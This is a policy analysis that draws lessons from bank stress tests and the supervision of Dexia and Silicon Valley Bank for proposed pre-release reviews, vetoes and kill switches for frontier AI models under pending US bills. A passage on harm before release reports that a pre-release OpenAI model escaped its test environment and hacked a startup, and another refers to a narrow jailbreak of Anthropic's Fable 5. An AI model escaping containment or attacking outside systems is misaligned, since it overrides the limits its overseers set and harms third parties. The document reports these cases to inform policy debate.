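Doerr (2019) found greater harm by looking at young firms, whose owners often borrow against their homes. During the recovery, young firms' share of employment was 0.8 percentage points lower in a county at the 75th percentile of tested banks' market share than in one at the 25th. That gap equals about a third of the average decline in entrepreneurship since 2007, and it was larger in industries where more founders use home equity. Both studies can be right, because a small bank's extra lending to an established shop does not replace a home equity loan for someone starting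 a business.

### Dexia passes and fails in 2011

Dexia lent mainly to local governments and had already needed a rescue in 2008. At the end of 2010 it had €17 billion of core capital against €141 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.1 per cent (Dexia, 2011). In the adverse scenario of the European Banking Authority's stress test, the ratio fell to 10.4 per cent, more than double the pass mark of 5 per cent. Only eight of the tested banks did better, according to FIRSTonline, an Italian news site. Better Markets' *Dexia poses setback for EBA stress tests* (2011) quotes the Financial Times as writing that Dexia had emerged as "one of the safest banks in Europe".

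The stress test results came out in July. According to the EBA (2011), supervisors were to demand a recovery plan by 15 October from every bank that had missed the pass mark. Dexia had passed, so it did not have to submit one. In October Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for Dexia's Belgian bank and to guarantee some of the group's borrowing.

The test compared losses with capital, but Dexia depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and lenders can withdraw funding long before a bank's capital runs out. The scenario also left out a default by a euro-area government, although Greece had needed its first bailout more than a year earlier and Dexia held a lot of government debt.

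The European Commission defended the stress test by saying that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). Markets had worsened, but a stress test is supposed to show what would happen if they did. The Commission made a better point when it said that banks had published their holdings of government debt, so outsiders could work out for themselves what a default would do.

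The test's purpose may have made it harder to choose a scenario that included a government default. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* describes the assumptions and methods as "intended to restore confidence" in the tested banks. If many banks had failed under such a scenario, the test would have worked against that aim.

### The checks that did not yet apply to Silicon Valley Bank

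Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money, most of it uninsured. The bank put much of this money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors began to withdraw. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

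In its April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve explained that several rules for large banks did not yet apply to the bank. It crossed the threshold of $100 billion in assets in June 2021, but had time to adjust under the rules. Its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024, so it had no stress capital buffer either. It would have faced a test sooner if Congress and the Federal Reserve had not loosened the rules in 2018 and 2019.

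The older rules would also have required SVB to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. By that standard it was about 9 per cent short in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. The rules would also have reduced its reported capital by $1.9 billion, by making it count losses on bonds it might sell.

These rules might have made managers act earlier, but they might not have saved the bank. They would still have left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity. A month's supply of cash is also a weak defence against losing most deposits in two days. An earlier stress test could even have been reassuring. The Federal Reserve's harshest scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, and falling rates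 would have made SVB's bonds more valuable.

### The faults that supervisors saw

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A finding is a formal notice of a fault that the bank must fix. Most of the steps in the table come from the fuller account of supervision that the Federal Reserve published with its review.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
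|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Risk management had been weak in several reviews | Rated management satisfactory and liquidity strong |
| November 2021 | The bank's plans for a shortage of cash had basic flaws | Issued six findings, but put off new ratings |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three findings, then downgraded governance in August |
| From July 2022 | The bank kept failing its own test for a shortage of cash | Treated the shortfall as an operational matter |
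| November 2022 | Its forecasts of interest rate risk were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned a downgrade |
| March 2023 | All of the above | Had an enforcement agreement in draft when the bank failed |

Supervisors issued the six findings on liquidity 16 months before SVB failed. They considered a downgrade that autumn but decided they lacked support for it, because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. SVB had moved from the examiners for regional banks to those for large banks, and it kept its old rating. The new team needed time to learn about the bank and was allowed to issue its first ratings six months late.

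Staff also told the review that they had felt pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. When the bank failed, the later agreement had been in preparation for more than seven months, partly because several offices had to agree on the text. Scheduled supervision of SVB had fallen by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing quickly.

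Supervisors were also slow to recognise the interest rate risk that caused much of the damage. SVB had breached its own limits for this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it ended a breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, much as JPMorgan had ended a limit breach in 2012 by adopting a new model. Examiners noted weaknesses in 2020 and 2021 but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022.

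The Federal Reserve's checks on its own supervisors also gave no warning. In 2022, staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the team that supervised SVB.

### More power, or better attention

The April 2023 review concluded that supervisors had been too slow, too keen on consensus and too concerned with collecting more evidence. It called for stronger rules and for changes in how supervisors behave. Michael Barr, then in charge of supervision, has kept to this view. In November 2025 he gave a speech in favour of strong supervision and criticised cuts to supervisory staff, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Releases Memo Regarding Approach to Bank Supervision*.

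Others think supervisors already had enough power and were looking at the wrong things. A witness told Congress in May 2023 that bank supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting" (House Oversight Committee, 2023). The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) told the Senate banking committee that anyone could see SVB's condition in its ordinary public reports, without a stress test. Kupiec also denied that the 2018 law had anything to do with the failure.

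The list of open findings gives this side some support. About 15 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, while seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. A board that receives 31 findings may not realise that a few could decide whether the bank survives. But distraction does not explain why so little changed in the 16 months after supervisors told the bank about the six liquidity findings.

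The second view has shaped policy since 2025. That November, Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, issued principles telling staff to concentrate on material financial risks, which she said would "sharpen" the central bank's focus (Fortune, 2025). An April 2026 update mostly refined the principles and on balance favours the banks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

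The OCC and the FDIC went further with a binding rule, in force since 2 November 2026. Examiners may now issue a formal finding only if a practice is imprudent and could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm, if it has already done such harm, or if the bank has broken a banking law. Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses, but the bank may ignore them, as the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

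Both agencies cite SVB as a reason for the rule. Some commenters replied that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the OCC (2026) answered that this did not match the agencies' experience. Travis Hill, now FDIC chairman, says the rule focuses oversight rather than weakening it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*.

Under the new standard, examiners could probably still have issued the findings on SVB's liquidity and interest rate risk, but they would have had more trouble lowering the bank's overall rating. They lowered it to less than satisfactory in August 2022, although management was the only one of the six component ratings that was that low. Under the Federal Reserve's new principles, staff should not give management extra weight (Simpson Thacher, 2025), so the overall rating might have stayed satisfactory. A rule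 that requires a link to financial harm also works only if examiners recognise the harm, and SVB's supervisors did not treat interest rates as a material risk until late 2022.

In June 2026 federal regulators proposed to reshape the six-part rating system, according to *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026). In October, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was reorganising its supervision into five regions and planned to raise the bank size at which tougher standards begin. The last such increase, in 2018, delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

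The reformers have a good case for fewer, more important findings. But they also want examiners to meet a higher standard before criticising a bank, and SVB's examiners were already waiting for more proof. A short list of serious findings, each with a fixed date by which supervisors must act, would be safer.

### Which mistakes a release review could catch

A review before release is best at catching existing faults that someone knows how to test for, such as a safeguard that fails under a known attack or weights stored where a thief could copy them. It also avoids one weakness in the supervision of SVB, which could carry on while officials drafted an agreement. A developer that needs sign-off has a reason to deal with a fault quickly, because it cannot release the new model until it does. Its older models would stay on sale, however, and officials would need a separate power to intervene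 over faults in those.

Reviewers are more likely to miss a danger that the test leaves out. The scenario used to test Dexia had no government default, and the Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario had no rise in interest rates. The US benchmark for AI models has a similar gap because it measures only hacking skill. Reviewers could reduce this problem by asking a separate team to propose dangers that the standard tests don't cover, including politically awkward ones.

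Long grace periods would be much more dangerous in AI than in banking. SVB's first stress test was due more than two years after it crossed the threshold. On METR's recent trend, AI time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years. A developer that newly qualifies for review should therefore face it at its next release. Risk can also move, as small business lending did, if people who lose access to one model because of a review turn to an unreviewed model with weaker safeguards.

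A pass can do harm if people read it as a guarantee. A hospital might skip its own tests of an AI model because the government had cleared it, just as an investor might have bought Dexia's bonds because the bank passed the European stress test in July 2011. The public notice should therefore state which version reviewers tested, which dangers they tested for, which known dangers they did not test for, and when the clearance expires.

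Officials' own earlier decisions can mislead them too. SVB's supervisors hesitated to lower a rating that colleagues had just given, and an official who has publicly cleared a model may be even more reluctant to reverse that decision. A team that did not take part in the clearance should handle new evidence of danger, and evidence that would have justified refusing a model's release should be enough to suspend it.

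## Whether a veto over high-capability releases is workable

If officials can suspend a released model on the same grounds on which they could have refused its release, a veto adds protection only against harm that a suspension would come too late to prevent. It also makes every developer wait. The banking record is an imperfect guide to whether the added protection justifies the delay, because AI developers differ from banks in ways that change both the harm at stake and the burden of waiting.

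### Where developers differ from banks

Delaying a bank's dividend does the public almost no harm, but delaying a model's release keeps its benefits from everyone who would have used it. Some of this loss is avoidable, because reviewers can start before training ends and vetted partners can use the model during the review. Most users also still have older models, so they miss an improvement rather than lose a service. Older models are a weaker substitute for the most capable new ones, which may do things no older model can, such as finding a flaw in hospital software before attackers do.

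Banks also have a long record of losses. A supervisor can estimate from several recessions how defaults rise with unemployment, but nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that way. But the record helped bank regulators less than one might expect. OFHEO had nearly two decades of mortgage data and still forecast only a fifth to a quarter of the defaults that occurred. Most of the Federal Reserve's objections concerned planning, which supervisors judged without loss statistics.

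A release reviewer can similarly find out whether a model completes a listed attack and how long testers need to defeat its safeguards. The lack of data matters more if the law requires probability estimates. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have outside verifiers assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers.

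Publishing a model's weights strengthens the case for a veto because, like paying a dividend, it cannot be undone. A later order could still limit the damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a model would generally extend to fine-tuned versions of it and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

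Some harm happens before there is any release to veto. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported in July that a pre-release OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped its test environment and hacked a technology startup. A review that began when OpenAI asked to launch the model would have missed this. The regime could add an earlier check, before a developer first uses a much more capable model internally, and let officials suspend internal use in an emergency. Both are harder to enforce than a rule about launches, because internal use is less visible to outsiders.

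Politicians object most often that foreign competitors would gain ground. President Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September, citing Chinese President Xi's announcement that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The strength of this objection depends on how long a review takes. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other developers. If their lead were a hypothetical six months, a fixed 30-day review would leave them five months ahead in released models, while an 18-month review would put them a year behind. Even a short American review can't stop Americans from downloading unreviewed Chinese models, so it protects them less as foreign open models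 catch up.

Supervisors have lasting power over a bank because it cannot operate without a charter. A developer needs no charter and could threaten to leave the United States, but the threat is credible only if the company is willing to give up American customers, since a law can apply to anyone who sells in the country, wherever they have their headquarters. A developer that moved would also have to persuade its staff to follow, and taking its weights abroad would be much more clearly an export than letting a foreigner use a model over the internet.

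Most of these replies assume a short review that covers few models. Whether a government could run one is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### How many reviewers it would take

The inputs in this example are invented. Six developers each submit five covered releases a year, which makes 30 reviews. If each review lasts 30 days, the average number running at once is 30 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 2.5. If each review takes a team of 12, the reviewer needs about 30 specialists.

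| Reviews a year | Length of each | Running at once, on average | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 days | 2.5 | 30 |
| 30 | 90 days | 7.4 | 89 |
| 300 | 30 days | 24.7 | 296 |

Recruiting specialists would be harder than paying them, because the developers want the same people. The FRONTIER Act classes a developer as "very large" only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost less than 1 per cent of one such company's average yearly spending on AI development.

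The last row shows why the trigger for review matters. Three hundred submissions would be about one a week from each developer, and a rule that covered every new checkpoint or added tool could easily produce that many. A reviewer with 30 specialists would then have to review each submission superficially or let a queue build up.

Thirty specialists would also cover only the average workload. They make up two and a half teams of 12, and if launches came at random times, three or more reviews would be running about 45 per cent of the time. Even four full teams, or 48 people, would be too few about 10 per cent of the time. Real launches may cluster more than random ones because developers respond to one another. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone 17 days later. A reviewer could borrow staff from national laboratories for busy months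 if it had trained them beforehand.

### What the reviewers would get wrong

Now suppose that two of the 30 releases are dangerous, and that the review catches 70 per cent of dangerous releases and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. In an average year it would stop 1.4 dangerous releases, miss 0.6 and wrongly stop 2.8 of the 28 safe ones. These numbers are also invented, and the number of dangerous releases is the least certain. The second column changes only that number, to one every five years.

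| Yearly average | Two dangerous releases a year | One every five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous releases stopped | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Dangerous releases missed | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Safe releases stopped | 2.8 | 2.98 |
| Safe releases stopped for each dangerous one | 2 | 21 |

The same reviewers, with the same error rates, look reasonably accurate in the first column and obstructive in the second. Much of the disagreement about a veto is therefore about how common dangerous releases are and how much harm they would do. Better tests could reduce the reviewers' errors without settling that disagreement.

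Reviews also delay safe models. If a wrongly stopped release loses another 90 days, safe models lose 28 × 30 = 840 days to ordinary reviews and 2.8 × 90 = 252 days to wrongful refusals. That is about 780 days of delay, spread across all the safe models, for each dangerous release stopped, or about 8,300 days if dangerous releases come only once in five years. Ordinary reviews account for most of the delay in both cases. Starting each review 20 days before the model is ready would save 560 days in the first case, more than twice as much as eliminating every wrongful refusal.

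If a developer can resubmit the same model, a dangerous model gets another chance to pass. One with a 30 per cent chance of passing a single review has a 51 per cent chance of passing at least one of two independent reviews. Reviewers should therefore require the developer to tell them what it has changed, and should start from the earlier results.

The table leaves out what may be the largest benefit, which is that developers expecting a review have a reason to fix their safeguards before submitting a model. Banks likewise reduced their planned payouts to avoid an objection from the Federal Reserve.

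### The law a durable veto would need

The executive order and the export law behind the 2026 reviews are a weak basis for a lasting veto. A later president could revoke the order in a day, and a court could reject this use of export law. A lasting veto would need its own statute, which would have to define the models it covers, list the dangers that justify a refusal, specify who has to prove what, set a deadline, and provide for court review.

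The list of dangers would protect developers as well as the public. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested, or could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. If a law allowed refusals only for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a court could strike down a refusal made for any other reason. The organisation also wants Congress to consider giving itself the power to override restrictions, whatever legal authority officials had used. That power might deter abuse, but Congress would seldom act fast enough to save an individual release.

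Refusing to let a developer publish its weights would also face a free-speech objection, because courts are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. Congress could make these refusals more likely to survive in court by limiting them to severe dangers and requiring a judge to rule quickly.

### What the bills in Congress offer

Only one of the main proposals clearly includes a veto, and its authors have not published a text.

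| Proposal | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Testing, with the tester undecided | Government could block certain unsafe models |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Federal evaluation | Accounts differ |
| Secure AI Act, S. 5061 | NSA gets access 21 days ahead | None |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Developer publishes a report | Temporary emergency orders |
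| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating the first of these with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government would have. Two Senate aides said the draft would also make developers responsible for designing safe products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

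By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). If a bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Accounts differ on whether it contains a veto. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes fines of $1 million a day for developers that deploy a model without taking part in a federal evaluation. PYMNTS describes a ban on deployment until the model meets criteria set by the programme. Under the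 first reading, a developer could take part in the evaluation, be told that its model was dangerous, and still release it. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender reported, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The FRONTIER Act is much more detailed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its other main champion is Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in two House committees. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but no release would have to wait for a decision. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds of deaths, injuries and damage as California's law, and covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack without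 human oversight.

A first order could rest on a preliminary judgement and would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding on the current facts. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the developer could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. These terms place the burden on the government, whereas a bank had to satisfy the Federal Reserve about its capital plan.

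Under the bill, Lutnick could still have suspended Fable 5 at once in June 2026, and the whole 18-day shutdown would have fitted within a first order. But he would have had to explain in writing why there was no time to give notice, describe the danger and state what would end the suspension. He would also have had to connect a narrow jailbreak to a possible catastrophe, which looks difficult on the public evidence. Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could write the same exploit, might not have been enough, because the bill excludes risks from publicly accessible information only if people can get that information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

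The bill would leave two gaps. It makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. Officials could therefore present a similar shutdown as an ordinary export control and avoid the new safeguards. The bill also lets officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but not lower it, so they would have to ask Congress to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

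Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the simpler AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* gives a revenue threshold of $500 million and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill, arguing that advanced models should never go into use "without a reliable off switch" (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*). The requirement would be useful alongside any emergency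 power, since an order achieves little if the company can't carry it out quickly, but it does nothing about copies on other people's computers.

### The case for a veto

The Senate negotiators' draft includes a power to block releases, and Anthropic called for such a power, under a fair statutory process, on the day the government shut down the company's models. The best argument for it is that the developer holds more of the evidence, having spent months with the model when officials have seen it for only a few weeks. If officials must prove danger before they can act, missing evidence makes release more likely, and a developer may gain by leaving some tests undone. Under a veto, the developer has to supply the missing evidence, as Citigroup had to after the objection to its capital plan in 2014.

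Other groups want most of this without explicitly asking for a veto. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before developers deploy them internally or to the public. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something similar in October, with standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and continuous testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that a committee aide left enforcement for later negotiations. A standard that a model must meet before release becomes a veto if someone outside the company decides whether the model meets it, so these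 groups will eventually have to say who decides.

### The case for disclosure and liability

Supporters of disclosure would let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to explain their decisions. Before the events of 2026, Dario Amodei urged Congress to require developers of powerful models to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A Senate measure reported in September would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

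Liability makes the developer pay if its decision turns out badly. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed civil and criminal liability for the developers and operators of AI agents that hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Hawley backs both a liability bill and an evaluation bill, so supporters of one need not oppose the other.

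This approach avoids the queue, the wrongful refusals and the political control of releases. It also leaves the decision to the people who know the model best and gives them a reason to take care. For ordinary harms, such as an agent that damages a customer's files, it is probably better.

Liability for damages deters catastrophes much less well than smaller harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects to earn $3 billion from a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it gains by going ahead. Bank shareholders who collected dividends in 2008 had a similar incentive. Executives could face criminal liability personally, but prosecutors would first have to show which model had helped an attacker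 and what the company knew.

Disclosure requirements also meet resistance when they let outsiders inspect developers. Industry objected to the audand data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the House legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft's rules for frontier models closely followed the laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so the largest developers already had to prepare for many of them.

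### The case for review without power to block

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and operating details at least 21 days before launch or pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that developers could still launch without government approval and would not have to fix anything.

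Warner's bill also covers any model that performs at a high level, or that someone could modify to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). This capability test would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but developers would find it harder to know whether the law applied to their models.

Three weeks' warning is valuable even if officials can't stop the launch. They could alert software companies to flaws the model finds, prepare hospitals and banks for new kinds of attack, and learn what the next model may be able to do. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which supports the bill, favours its evaluations for a similar reason, because they would keep the government informed about a fast-changing field. Officials without a veto also have less to offer companies in exchange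 for favours.

The obvious weakness is that a developer can ignore the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the Commerce Department's testing centre must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may launch. The paper concludes that the check is only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up with every release. By the earlier calculation, a centre with two and a half teams would be short of staff nearly half the time.

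Combining Warner's early access with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fix much of this. The government would see each model before launch and could suspend it on proof of a serious danger, much like the notice rule for buying control of a bank. For a model sold as a service, this looks better than a veto, because officials could still intervene after launch and would stop fewer safe models. The case for a veto is stronger for downloadable weights, where an order that comes a week late is worthless and the developer should have to fill the gaps in the evidence before release.

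### Whether secret rules favour the largest developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition that asked the White House to publish its review framework. According to Stan, the coalition had more than 25 members and argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. A small company may learn what reviewers want only after it has finished its model, and investors may hesitate to fund a company that can't tell them when it can start selling its model.

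Early access raises the same concern. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the executive order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that may use a model before everyone else. It proposes that the government publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without them, a hospital group or a small security company cannot show that it qualifies, which favours companies that can ask their contacts in Washington for access.

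Publishing the procedure would answer most of this charge, but larger companies would still have an advantage. If preparing a file for review cost $5 million (an invented figure), a company with yearly revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the file, while a company with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. Anthropic can support a strict statutory process more comfortably than a new competitor can, since it already has the staff to satisfy one.

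The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues and AI budgets. This spares small companies the burden, but a small company that builds a dangerous model also gets less scrutiny. It would be fairer to apply the same test to every model above the capability threshold and have the government pay for testing smaller developers' models, perhaps with a fee on the largest developers.
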